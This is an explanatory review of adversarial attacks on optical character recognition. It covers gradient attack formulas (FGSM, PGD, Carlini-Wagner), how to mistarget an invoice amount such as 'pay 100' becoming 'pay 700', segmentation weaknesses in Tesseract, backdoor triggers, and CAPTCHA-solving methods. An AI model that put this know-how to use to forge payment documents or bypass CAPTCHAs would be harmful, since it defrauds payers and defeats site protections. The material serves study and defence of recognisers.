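# Adversarial attacks on optical character recognition, from signal-processing readers to deep recognisers

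## What text recognition does and what counts as an attack

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of printed or handwritten text into a character string that a computer can search, sort and calculate with. Banks use it on cheques, accounts departments on invoices, and libraries on old books, and traffic cameras use it to read number plates. In many of these jobs nobody compares the string with the image afterwards, because the software is meant to spare people that reading. An adversarial attack on OCR exploits this by altering the image so that a person still reads the original text but the software returns a different one.

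### One line of an invoice

Suppose a clerk scans a supplier's invoice that contains the line "pay 100". Most OCR systems first clean up the image. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) describes a typical sequence in which filters remove specks, the Hough transform finds the angle of the text lines so that the software can level the page, and binarisation separates ink from paper by forcing every pixel to black or white. Phone photographs need more work. The system in *Design and Implementation of an OCR-Powered Pipeline for Table Extraction from Invoices* (2025) finds the outline of the sheet, locates its four corners and warps the picture until the sheet is a flat rectangle.

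Next, layout analysis divides the page into text blocks and tables, crops each line out of them, and rescales the crop to the size of the recogniser's training images. This reduces the invoice to a strip of pixels showing "pay 100".

The recogniser maps this strip to text. Older recognisers first cut the strip into single characters. Many later ones take the whole strip and compute, for each narrow slice, a probability for every character in the alphabet. A decoder then assembles the most probable string. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) attacks Tesseract, an open-source program that works this way, with 111 possible outputs per slice.

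Many systems then correct errors in the recognised text. The pipeline in *Benchmarking OCR Pipelines with Adaptive Enhancement for Multi-Domain Retail Bill Digitization* (2026) swaps characters that OCR often confuses, such as 0 and O or 5 and S, standardises dates and currencies, and repairs expected words like "Total" and "Invoice". Other systems compare each word with a dictionary. These corrections will fix "lnvoice", but they have no basis for changing a misread 700 back to 100, since both are valid amounts. The text then passes to other software, such as a payment program, a search index or a classifier that files the document.

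An outside attacker can alter only the input to this chain, either the paper before it is scanned or the image file before it is uploaded. The later stages run on somebody else's computer, and each may destroy the alteration before it reaches the recogniser. Song and Shmatikov's altered images failed on OCRopus, another open-source reader, because its clean-up reduces 8-bit grey values to a single bit, which removed almost all of the change. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also plant a backdoor, which causes a misreading only when the image contains a chosen trigger.

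### Attackers and bad scans

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles an original sample but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. For text, the natural test of resemblance is whether a human still reads the original words. An altered image can pass this test even if the change is noticeable, as when a person can read a handwritten digit through obvious grey speckle.

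If an invoice reads "pay 100", an untargeted attack succeeds when the recogniser outputs anything else. A targeted attack must produce a string the attacker chose beforehand, such as "pay 700". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful. In the invoice example, gibberish probably sends the document to a clerk, whereas a readable but wrong amount may go straight to payment.

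Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which for some services include confidence scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers the least informative case, a document reader that returns only the decoded string, with a cap on the number of queries. An attacker without white-box access can also use transfer, which means building the image against their own model and hoping it works on the real one. Transfer often succeeds between image classifiers, but Song and Shmatikov's images did not transfer to other OCR programs at all.

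NIST defines an attack on a model's integrity as "deliberate interference" and leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its scope. Real documents cause many recognition errors without any attack. *Multi-Stage Field Extraction of Financial Documents with OCR and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes scanned reports rotated at arbitrary angles and warns that uncorrected skew causes systematic recognition errors.

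Intent makes an alteration an attack, but an experiment must also show that the alteration matters, because a carefully computed change might do no more harm than the same amount of random noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the reason to expect more harm from the computed change. Suppose a reader computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker shifts each pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift pushes the sum the same way and the total change is $\varepsilon m n$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. For a strip 32 pixels high and 400 wide, with weights of equal size, the aligned change is about 113 times the typical random one (the square root of 12,800 pixels).

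Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same reasoning to apply, and their experiments on handwritten digits support this. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. Training on randomly perturbed digits reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial digits reduced it to 17.9%.

According to *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (2024), most OCR models also cope badly with natural disturbances, so a convincing OCR experiment needs the clean image and the same image with random noise, blur or compression as controls. Sun and colleagues list all of these controls in their design, along with ten repeated readings of the clean page, but their pilot appeared before those runs were complete.

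### The attack as an optimisation problem

The clean image is $x$, a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the alteration is $\delta$, a list of the same length. The recogniser is $f$, the true string is $t$ and the attacker's string is $t'$. The loss $L(f(x), t)$ is small when the recogniser gives $t$ a high probability. For many line readers this is the CTC loss, which sums over all the ways of spreading the string across the slices. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the image.

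An untargeted attacker makes the true string as improbable as a fixed limit allows:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

A targeted attacker can instead pull the output towards $t'$ and pay a price for every change:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,L(f(x+\delta),\,t')$$

In both, $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image with values between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attacker gives the string relative to the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

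The bars $\|\cdot\|$ denote a norm, a measure of size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of altered pixels. The choice of norm affects which change counts as larger. Darkening every pixel of the 12,800-pixel strip by 8/255, about 3% of the range, gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 3.5. Turning one white pixel black gives 1 for both of these norms. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly.

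The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),t)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, $t'$ replaces $t$ and the plus becomes a minus. The method needs only one gradient computation, but it is crude because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss well only near $x$.

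Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $k$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which clips any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of digits and small photographs, so it is a reasonable guess that the conjecture also holds for text readers.

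Carlini and Wagner drop the fixed budget and search for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x,\,x+\delta) + c\,g(x+\delta)$$

$D$ is the distance between the two images under one of the norms. The function $g$ is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. For a classifier they recommend

$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t'} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_{t'},\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, $t'$ is here the attacker's label, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which it should win. They find the smallest workable $c$ by binary search. To keep pixels in range they write each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise $w$ freely.

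A recogniser does not output a single row of label scores for a line of text, so Song and Shmatikov replace $g$ with the CTC loss. This loss stays above zero even when the attack succeeds, so the attacker has to run the decoder to check whether the string has changed.

All three methods treat pixels as continuous numbers, but an image file stores 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting an attack as successful. Saving as JPEG is a bigger problem because, as Sun and colleagues note, it can push the largest pixel change past the attacker's budget.

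### Why a page is harder to attack than a photograph, and easier

A digit classifier has ten possible answers, but a text recogniser can return any string of any length, so a targeted attack has to get the length and every character right. An attacker also cannot prepare perturbations for individual letters and reuse them in any word, because a recurrent network's internal features depend on the surrounding text. In Song and Shmatikov's example, a perturbation that turns the "in" of "include" into "ex" may have no effect on "internally".

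White paper also makes an attack harder to hide, because noise that would blend into a photograph of a dog's fur is visible on a blank page. Pure white pixels are already at maximum brightness, so the attacker can only darken them, which leaves grey specks around the words. Tesseract also rejects images it scores as too noisy and returns no text.

An attacker needs to change very little. One changed digit in an invoice's amount costs money, even though a clerk or a dictionary will correct twenty garbled letters in the supplier's address. Work on classifiers often assumes that nearly identical images belong to the same class, but Song and Shmatikov point out that this fails for text, where "hire" and "fire" differ by a few strokes. This also limits what counts as an adversarial attack, because redrawing a 1 until people read it as a 7 is ordinary forgery.

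### Counting the damage

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The edit distance between "pay 100" and "pay 700" is 1. The character error rate (CER) is the edit distance divided by the length of the true text. "Pay 100" has seven characters, including the space, so the CER is 1/7, or about 14%. A recogniser that returned "pqy 100" would have the same CER, but the error would be harmless. The CER can exceed 100% if the output is much longer than the true text.

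The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion, so the same attack can have different success rates under different criteria. Sun and colleagues use a similarity ratio, which is twice the number of characters in matching blocks divided by the combined length of the two strings. They count an untargeted attack as successful only if the output is not empty and its similarity to the clean reading is at most 0.05. In their single-word tests, Song and Shmatikov count outputs that exactly match the target word.

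| Output | Edit distance | CER | Similarity | Any error | Exact target "pay 700" | Non-empty, similarity ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay 700 | 1 | 14% | 0.86 | yes | yes | no |
| pqy 100 | 1 | 14% | 0.86 | yes | no | no |
| p4y IOO | 4 | 57% | 0.43 | yes | no | no |
| (empty) | 7 | 100% | 0 | yes | no | no |

The same four outputs give a success rate of 100%, 25% or 0%, depending on the threshold, and under the strictest one the sevenfold payment does not count as a success. None of the nine pages in Sun and colleagues' pilot met that threshold. On a separate demonstration page, the model fell into a loop and the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411, but the similarity was 0.0571, still slightly too high to count.

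An attack's success rate also depends on how difficult the target is. With one of the objective functions that Carlini and Wagner tried on a digit classifier, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the easiest wrong label, 44% against a random one and 18% against the hardest. An OCR study that picks its targets from visually similar words is closer to the easy end. Errors on clean images can also inflate the rate, since an attacker doesn't need to change a line that the reader already misreads.

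Perturbation budgets are just as hard to compare. The same visible change has twice the L2 norm if pixel values run from −1 to 1, as Tesseract's do, instead of 0 to 1, and making the same change to each pixel of a larger image also raises the norm. Papers also differ in what they treat as the correct text. Sun and colleagues compute their final error rates against human-checkable reference annotations, while *Benchmarking OCR Pipelines with Adaptive Enhancement for Multi-Domain Retail Bill Digitization* uses a majority vote of three OCR outputs as its reference, so an error that two of the three share counts as correct.

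## Filters, shape features and segmentation: recognition before deep learning

Machines read print before electronic computers existed. *Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) lists a digit recogniser from 1929, a machine for both letters and digits from 1953, and a mail sorter in the United States and a British banking system from 1965. Designers often adapted the text to the machine. Banks printed account numbers in magnetic ink, with digits whose shapes give distinct signals at the reading head. OCR-A, a typeface from the 1960s, has plain strokes of even width and exaggerates the differences between similar characters. VanderLugt (1984) recalls in *Optical Pattern Recognition* that the main unknown was the character's position once size, angle and typeface were controlled.

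### Templates and matched filters

Template matching needs one stored picture of each character. Write ink as +1 and paper as −1, and let $x$ be the input and $t$ a template with the same number of pixels. The score of the template is

$$s_t=\sum_i x_i t_i$$

Each pixel where the two agree adds 1 and each pixel where they disagree subtracts 1. The reader returns the character with the highest score. Moya, García and Ferreira (1996) note that correlation, as this kind of score is known, measures similarity in a way connected with the mean-squared difference between the patterns. The connection follows from expanding the square:

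$$\|x-t\|_2^2=\|x\|_2^2+\|t\|_2^2-2s_t$$

All templates made of +1 and −1 have the same norm, so the template with the highest score is the one closest to the input in L2 distance.

If the character's position is unknown, the reader must slide the template over the page and compute a score for every shift $u$. VanderLugt writes that this took considerable time because early systems could not search all positions in parallel. Fourier transforms offer a shortcut. They describe an image as a sum of wave patterns, with an amplitude and a phase for each spatial frequency $\nu$. If $X$ and $T$ are the transforms of the page and the template, the scores for all shifts are

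$$C(u)=\mathcal F^{-1}\{X(\nu)\,T^*(\nu)\}$$

where $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse transform and the star denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of every phase. Suppose the page contains the template at position $d$. Its transform is then $T(\nu)e^{-2\pi i\nu\cdot d}$, and multiplying by $T^*(\nu)$ gives $|T(\nu)|^2e^{-2\pi i\nu\cdot d}$. The template's own phases have cancelled. The remaining waves all crest together at $u=d$ and nowhere else, which produces a peak there. A filter proportional to $T^*$ is a matched filter, and Lohmann (1983), in *Optical matched filtering for character recognition*, describes its output in just these terms, as a peak at the location of the target.

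A lens can do this calculation with light. *Fourier Optical Signal Processors* (Horner and Flannery, 1990) reviews an arrangement in which laser light passes through a transparency of the page and a lens forms the Fourier transform in its focal plane. A filter in that plane multiplies the transform by $T^*$, and a second lens turns the product back into an image with a bright spot at each match. Horner and Flannery estimate that a device about a foot long, with an input of 256 by 256 samples, does the work of $4\times10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second.

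The filter was hard to make because photographic film records the brightness of light but not its phase. VanderLugt (1964), in *Signal detection by complex spatial filtering*, described a solution closely related to holography. Light carrying the template's transform meets a plain reference beam on the film, and the interference fringes between them encode the phase, so nobody has to calculate the transform. But film is slow to expose and develop, and a reader needs many filters to search an alphabet. Horner and Flannery concluded that optical correlation had found little practical use. Digital systems could make the same comparison without film. The patent *Method and Apparatus for Pattern Recognition*, which discusses magnetic-ink characters on bank documents, describes a method that computes the transforms of the unknown and reference patterns and looks for the best match.

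The filter searches every position at once, but only at one size and one angle. In *Position, rotation, and scale invariant optical correlation*, Casasent and Psaltis (1976) tested an aerial photograph and found that either a 2% change in scale or a 3.5° rotation reduced the peak's signal-to-noise ratio from 30 decibels to 3, a factor of about 500. They also found that the ratio falls faster for images with more detail, so a single printed character would probably tolerate larger changes. A change of typeface is harder to correct than a tilt, because the strokes themselves no longer match the template.

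One remedy is to store a separate filter for each size and angle, but when many filters share one hologram, the light efficiency falls with the square of their number. Casasent and Psaltis instead transformed the input. They took the magnitude of the Fourier transform, which does not change when the object moves, and redrew it in polar coordinates with a logarithmic radius. Enlarging the object then shifts the redrawn pattern along one axis, and rotating it shifts the pattern along the other. A second correlation can find both shifts. They tested this on a square and a resized, rotated copy, and the two output peaks together came within 8% of the peak for an exact match.

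A text reader that discards the Fourier phase cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 of the same shape, because an image has the same Fourier magnitude when it is rotated 180 degrees.

### How much change a template withstands

A matched filter is a weighted sum of pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that many tiny, aligned changes add up in this kind of reader. However, a small calculation made for this report indicates that, in the simplest case, a matched filter is not an easy target.

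Let $a$ and $b$ be two templates with $n$ pixels of +1 or −1 that differ in $k$ of them. A clean image of $a$ scores $n$ against its own template and $n-2k$ against $b$, so it wins by $2k$. An attacker now adds a change $\delta$ of at most $e$ to each pixel. The lead of $a$ over $b$ becomes

$$\sum_i(a_i-b_i)(a_i+\delta_i)=2k+\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\delta_i\ \ge\ 2k-2ke$$

because $a_i-b_i$ is zero where the templates agree and ±2 at the $k$ pixels where they differ. The wrong character can win only if $e$ is above 1. Pixels run from −1 to 1, so this is half the pixel range. At $e=1$ the attacker has turned all $k$ deciding pixels mid-grey, and a human would also struggle to say which character it was.

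If a lower-case "c" and "e" differ only in the ten pixels of the crossbar, the correct character leads by 20 before any attack. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of the pixel range, about 0.063 in these units, can reduce that lead only to 18.7. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by 0.4, so the worst-case change is about three times as effective, but still too small to alter which character is recognised. Larger characters are no easier to attack, because the lead and the worst shift both grow in proportion to $k$, the number of differing pixels.

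The weights explain why. For any weighted sum with weights $w$ that is positive when $a$ should win, a flip needs

$$e>\frac{\sum_i w_ia_i}{\sum_i|w_i|}$$

For a black-and-white image this ratio cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if every nonzero weight has the same sign as its pixel, as in a plain template. A reader whose weights are large but mostly cancel on the clean image has a much smaller ratio, so small aligned changes can defeat it.

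Besides the limit on each pixel, the attack can be measured by the number of pixels reversed or by its L2 norm. Each reversal at a deciding pixel reduces the lead by 4, and six are enough to turn the "e" into a "c". They would erase most of the crossbar, which amounts to redrawing the letter. The smallest change that produces a tie has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{k}$, here about 3.2.

Real systems differ from this case in ways that mostly help the attacker. VanderLugt explains that the matched-filter model assumes noise of equal strength at all frequencies, which real scenes do not have. Designers therefore added prewhitening, which divides the filter by the power of the expected noise and so boosts frequencies where noise is weak. Horner and Flannery review a related design, the phase-only filter, which keeps the phase of $T^*$ and sets every amplitude to 1. In simulations, its peak was narrower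 and 50 to 500 times higher than the matched filter's. Both designs change the weights, so they no longer match the signs of the clean pixels and the ratio generally falls below 1, by an amount that depends on the filter. An attacker would gain most by putting the change at frequencies the filter boosts.

Thresholds can help or hinder an attacker. A reader may reject an image unless the highest-scoring letter has a clear lead. If the required lead is 80% of that letter's lead on the clean image, a change of $e=0.2$, a tenth of the pixel range, can cause a rejection, although it cannot produce a wrong letter. Converting each pixel to black or white at a mid-grey threshold before recognition removes every change below $e=1$ from a perfectly black-and-white page. In scans, however, pixels on the edge of a stroke are often grey, and one close to the threshold can flip after a tiny change.

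The calculation also assumes that the character is alone in its frame, correctly sized and positioned. Instead of shading pixels, an attacker can move the letter sideways by one pixel. A human would not notice the shift, but it reverses pixels along the letter's vertical edges, which is the largest possible change under the L-infinity norm. Much of the later work on character features was an attempt to remove this dependence on position, size and angle.

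### Outlines as Fourier series

A character's outline is a closed curve, so the coordinates of a point moving around it repeat, and a Fourier series can describe them. Granlund (1972), in *Fourier Preprocessing for Hand Print Character Recognition*, observed that the ordinary coefficients are awkward to classify because they depend on size and rotation and contain an arbitrary phase, but that more useful features can easily be derived from them.

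Dalitz, Brandt and colleagues (2013), in *Fourier Descriptors for Broken Shapes*, set out the steps. Take $N$ points along the outline, write each as a complex number $z(t)=x(t)+iy(t)$, and compute

$$c_k=\frac1N\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}z(t)\,e^{-2\pi ikt/N}$$

The coefficient $c_0$ is the outline's centre of gravity. Coefficients near either end of the list, such as $c_1$ and $c_{N-1}$, describe the broad shape, and those in the middle describe fine detail. Moving the character changes only $c_0$. Enlarging it by a factor $d$ multiplies every coefficient by $d$, and rotating it by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies every coefficient by $e^{i\varphi}$. Starting the trace $m$ points further along multiplies $c_k$ by $e^{2\pi ikm/N}$.

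These rules lead directly to the normalisations. Discarding $c_0$ removes position, and dividing by the magnitude of one coefficient removes size. Taking absolute values removes both rotation and the choice of starting point, at the cost of all phase information. Granlund's features keep part of the phase:

$$d_k=\frac{c_{1+k}\,c_{N+1-k}}{c_1^2}$$

Rotation multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{2i\varphi}$, and enlargement multiplies both by $d^2$, so both effects cancel. The effect of a new starting point also cancels, because the indices in the numerator add up to $N+2$, which is equivalent to 2 in a series that repeats every $N$ steps.

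In tests by Dalitz and colleagues on 1,400 silhouettes from 70 classes, features with normalised phases performed worse than absolute values alone, even though they kept more information. To find out why, the researchers added random noise to the points of an outline 10,000 times. The phases varied much more than the magnitudes, and normalisation increased this variation by multiplying the phase angles by integers, some of them large. Using more than about 20 features generally did not improve recognition further.

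Zahn and Roskies (1972), in *Fourier Descriptors for Plane Closed Curves*, used the direction of the outline instead of its coordinates. Let $\phi(\ell)$ be the total angle through which the curve has turned after a distance $\ell$ from the starting point. A clockwise outline of length $L$ turns through $-2\pi$ in all. They define

$$\phi^*(t)=\phi\!\left(\frac{Lt}{2\pi}\right)+t,\qquad 0\le t\le2\pi$$

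The added $t$ cancels the steady turning of a circle, so $\phi^*$ is zero for a circle and measures how any other shape departs from one. It does not depend on position, size or orientation. For a polygon that bends by $\Delta\phi_j$ at a distance $\ell_j$ along the outline, the coefficients are

$$a_n=-\frac{1}{n\pi}\sum_j\Delta\phi_j\sin\frac{2\pi n\ell_j}{L},\qquad b_n=\frac{1}{n\pi}\sum_j\Delta\phi_j\cos\frac{2\pi n\ell_j}{L}$$

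The amplitude $A_n=\sqrt{a_n^2+b_n^2}$ is also independent of the starting point. For a square, the contributions of the four equal, evenly spaced bends cancel unless $n$ is a multiple of 4, so the only nonzero amplitudes are $A_4=0.5$, $A_8=0.25$ and so on.

Zahn and Roskies traced a hand-printed 4 from a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and rebuilt a recognisable 4 from ten amplitudes and ten phases. They also plotted 117 hand-printed examples of 1, 2 and 3 by 13 writers, using only the first two amplitudes, to see how well the digits separated. They then used five amplitudes, which are too many to plot, and joined all 117 points into a tree with the smallest possible total length. Only four of its links connected different digits, and joining three groups takes at least two. The mixing came entirely from one writer whose 2s curled downwards. A shape and its mirror image have the same amplitudes,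 so to distinguish 2s from 5s they used a combination of two phases, which separated all but three of 80 samples.

Earlier experiments by E. L. Brill provide stronger evidence. With a reference set of about two samples per digit, his program reportedly misread 1.5% of 600 machine-printed numerals from 50 typefaces and 9.5% of 400 hand-printed numerals in 40 styles. Templates from two typefaces would have performed poorly on such varied numerals.

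Outline features need an intact outline. A printed "O" with an outer radius of 10 pixels and a stroke 2 pixels wide has an outer outline about 63 pixels long. A cut one pixel wide through the stroke removes only about two pixels of ink, but the outline now runs in through the gap, round the inside of the ring and out again, lengthening it to about 115 pixels. Every later bend lies at a new distance along the outline, so every coefficient may change. A human still sees an "O", and a template would lose only two matching pixels. Smoothing the outline by dropping high-order coefficients does not help, because the cut has altered the broad shape.

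A second cut splits the ring into two pieces, and then no single closed curve describes the letter. A stroke that touches the next letter gives the two characters one shared outline. Zahn and Roskies treated only single curves. Dalitz and colleagues addressed broken characters by following the convex hull, the tightest polygon without inward bends that encloses all the pieces, and recording the distance from each point to the nearest ink. On unbroken silhouettes, their best version performed nearly as well as a common outline method. They also tested the method on 640 signs from nineteenth-century chant books, some broken into as many as eight fragments. An earlier stage must still decide which fragments form one sign.

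### From page to characters in legacy Tesseract

That earlier stage is segmentation, which can make up much of a reader, as it does in Tesseract's original engine. HP developed the engine between 1984 and 1994 and released it as open source in 2005. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) describes its design. Tesseract 4 added a neural engine, which Song and Shmatikov attacked, but users can still select the original one.

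The legacy engine expects a black-and-white image, so binarisation comes first. The engine then finds connected components, which are groups of ink pixels that touch one another, and stores their outlines. It groups each outline with any outlines inside it, such as that of the hole in an "o", to form a blob. Because the engine records this nesting, it can also recognise white text on black.

To find lines, the engine sets aside blobs much smaller than the median height, which are probably punctuation, accents or specks. It sorts the rest from left to right and assigns each to a line, following the slope of the text so that it doesn't have to rotate a skewed page, which would degrade the image. After estimating a straight baseline for each line, it returns the small blobs to their lines and merges blobs that overlap horizontally by at least half. This joins accents to their letters and reconnects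 the pieces of some broken characters. Finally, it fits a smooth curve to each baseline, so it can handle text that bends near a book's spine.

Next, the engine finds the words in each line. Where all characters have the same width, it cuts the line into equal cells and does no further cutting or joining. In other typefaces, the width of a gap does not always show whether it separates two words. In one of Smith's examples, the gap between the two 1s in "11.9%" is about as wide as an ordinary space. The engine measures gaps only in the band between the baseline and the top of small letters such as "x", and decides on doubtful spaces only after recognising the words.

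The engine first tries to recognise the blobs as they are. If the result for a word is poor, it tries to cut the blob with the lowest confidence where the outline bends inwards, such as where an "r" touches an "m". It undoes any cut that does not improve confidence, but keeps a record of it. If the word is still poor after all the cuts, a search tries different ways of joining the fragments into characters, beginning with the most promising. Smith concedes that this scheme may be inefficient and miss important cuts.

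The classifier has to tolerate damage, since some of these pieces are broken characters. An early version used topological features, which describe how the parts of a shape connect, but these worked poorly on real images. Smith then tried the straight segments of the outline, but damage changes how an outline divides into segments. In his example, one side of the stem gives two main segments in an intact "h" and only one in a broken "h". His solution was to match 50 to 100 short segments from the unknown character, each with a position and an angle, against stored prototypes made of 10 to 20 long segments. Many short segments can match one long segment, so a missing piece has little effect on the match. The classifier first shortlists characters by a quick vote among the features, then uses a slower comparison to measure the distance to each. This worked well enough for Smith to train the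 classifier on 60,160 undamaged samples, when a commercial rival had used over a million.

For each way of cutting a word, the engine then finds the best string in each of several categories, including frequent words, dictionary words, numbers and the classifier's own first choices. It multiplies each string's total distance by a constant for its category and keeps the string with the lowest result. The engine can therefore choose a dictionary word over a string that fits the ink slightly better.

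The word "modern" shows what goes wrong when a boundary is misplaced. The first column below lists the pieces of ink that the classifier receives.

| Pieces of ink | Plausible output | Edit distance | In a dictionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| m · o · d · e · r · n | modern | 0 | yes |
| m · o · d · e · rn | modem | 2 | yes |
| m · o · c · l · e · r · n | moclern | 2 | no |
| r · n · o · d · e · r · n | rnodern | 2 | no |

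A missing boundary causes the characters on both sides of it to be misread, and an extra boundary turns one character into two wrong ones. Misreading "modern" as "modem" is the most dangerous error, because the joined "rn" resembles a well-formed "m" and "modem" is in the dictionary. The engine tries to split characters only when the result for a word is unsatisfactory, so it may never try to separate the "r" from the "n". The same error appears in the machine-read text of the US military's online copy of Horner and Flannery's report, which gives Horner's name as "Homer".

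Errors can also spread along a line. In fixed-width text, a wrong estimate of the cell width would put part of one character into the next character's cell, and the engine disables the steps that could repair this. The adaptive classifier can spread errors further. It learns the page's typeface from words the engine judged satisfactory, and the engine then makes a second pass to reread the words it recognised poorly. If the engine misreads "modern" as "modem" and judges the result satisfactory, the joined "rn" becomes a training sample for "m". Smith doesn't measure how often this happens.

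His error counts suggest that mistakes come in clusters. On four sets of documents in a 1995 test at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the engine got between 1.3% and 2.5% of characters wrong. It made 4.3 to 5.2 character errors for each word error, but this ratio is inflated because the word count leaves out common words such as "the". On newspapers, the 2007 version made 23% more character errors than its predecessor but 15% fewer word errors.

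Connectivity is the attractive target for an attacker in such a system, because a single pixel can determine whether two letters touch, whereas a template's score changes gradually as pixels change. If one pixel of paper separates an "r" from an "n", darkening it past the binarisation threshold turns two components into one. The filter for small specks does not remove that pixel, because it now belongs to a large blob. Cutting and rejoining may still recover the letters. CAPTCHA designers and image spammers later joined and broke characters to defeat this segmentation stage.

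Hidden Markov models were an early way to read a line without cutting it first. A narrow window moves across the line and produces a list of measurements $o_t$ at each step. The model represents each letter as a short chain of hidden states, roughly its left, middle and right parts, and the probability of a path $s$ through these states is

$$P(o,s)=\prod_t P(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,P(o_t\mid s_t)$$

with a fixed starting state $s_0$. The first factor is the probability of moving from one state to the next and the second is the probability of the measurements in that state. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path efficiently by keeping, at every step, only the best route into each state. Letter boundaries are then simply the places where this path passes from one letter's chain to another's. A dark pixel between "r" and "n" changes the measurements in a few windows, and the model can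 still prefer two letters if the rest of the evidence supports them. The same evidence can also move a boundary, however, so a change to one letter may alter how the model reads its neighbours.

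## Text distorted to defeat segmentation: CAPTCHAs and image spam

By the early 2000s, websites were using tests with distorted text to keep automated programs out. Such a test is called a CAPTCHA, short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, date the first such test to 1997, when researchers at the computer company DEC invented one to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk to the search engine AltaVista. Mori and Malik (2003) report in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* that programs were signing up for thousands of Yahoo's free email accounts every minute and sending junk mail from them, so Yahoo began asking each new user to identify a distorted word in an image.

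A CAPTCHA image is an untargeted adversarial example, since any wrong answer keeps out the program trying to read the image. CAPTCHA research usually calls this program an "attack", but "solver" is less confusing here.

### Degraded print and cluttered words

Coates, Baird and Fateman (2001) described an early design in *Pessimal Print*. They generated poor-quality images of printed words and looked for combinations of typeface and degradation that people could still read but several leading OCR programs could not. Blur can have this effect because it turns narrow gaps and thin strokes the same grey. Binarisation then either merges letters or breaks them, depending on which side of the threshold that grey falls, whereas people can read both merged and broken letters.

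Commercial OCR programs were a weak test of a CAPTCHA, because an attacker could write a program specifically to read its images. Designers encouraged people to try this. *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, by Baird and Luk, invited researchers in document analysis, computer vision and security to attack BaffleText, a CAPTCHA from the research centre PARC.

The best-known early solver dealt with Gimpy, a CAPTCHA from Manuel Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon University. A Gimpy image contains ten words, some of them duplicates, printed over one another in pairs, and the user must type any three. Yahoo used an easier version, EZ-Gimpy, with one distorted word on a cluttered background.

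Mori and Malik compared shapes by their edges. For each of a sample of edge points $p_i$, they counted how many other edge points $q$ lay in each direction and at each distance:

$$h_i(k)=\#\{q\ne p_i:\ (q-p_i)\in \text{bin}(k)\}$$

The bins are small near $p_i$ and larger further away, so a bent letter keeps most of its points in the same bins. Their program sampled such descriptions from the image and compared them with stored ones. The best matches then voted for a letter or word at a particular position. Clutter corrupted many of the samples, but each candidate's score used only the closest matches.

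They tested two versions of this on 191 EZ-Gimpy images. The first looked for letters, chained them from left to right and kept only dictionary words. It found the right word in 158 images (83%). The second looked for whole words and found the right one in 176 (92%). On Gimpy, the second version found three correct words in 33% of 24 images. The sample is small, but even a far lower success rate would be too high for a website to tolerate.

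Gimpy's clutter was effective against segmentation. Mori and Malik cut letter-sized patches out of the images and found them nearly impossible to read, even for a person. But the whole word was still clear, and Gimpy drew its words from a list of only 411, so a program could compare whole words without isolating any letters. EZ-Gimpy's list had 561 words, so a random guess would pass about once in 561 attempts. Moy and colleagues (2004), in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, later identified the EZ-Gimpy word 99% of the time with a correlation method, a relative of template matching, which such distortions might seem to rule out. They also read all four letters of another variant, Gimpy-r, 78% of the time.

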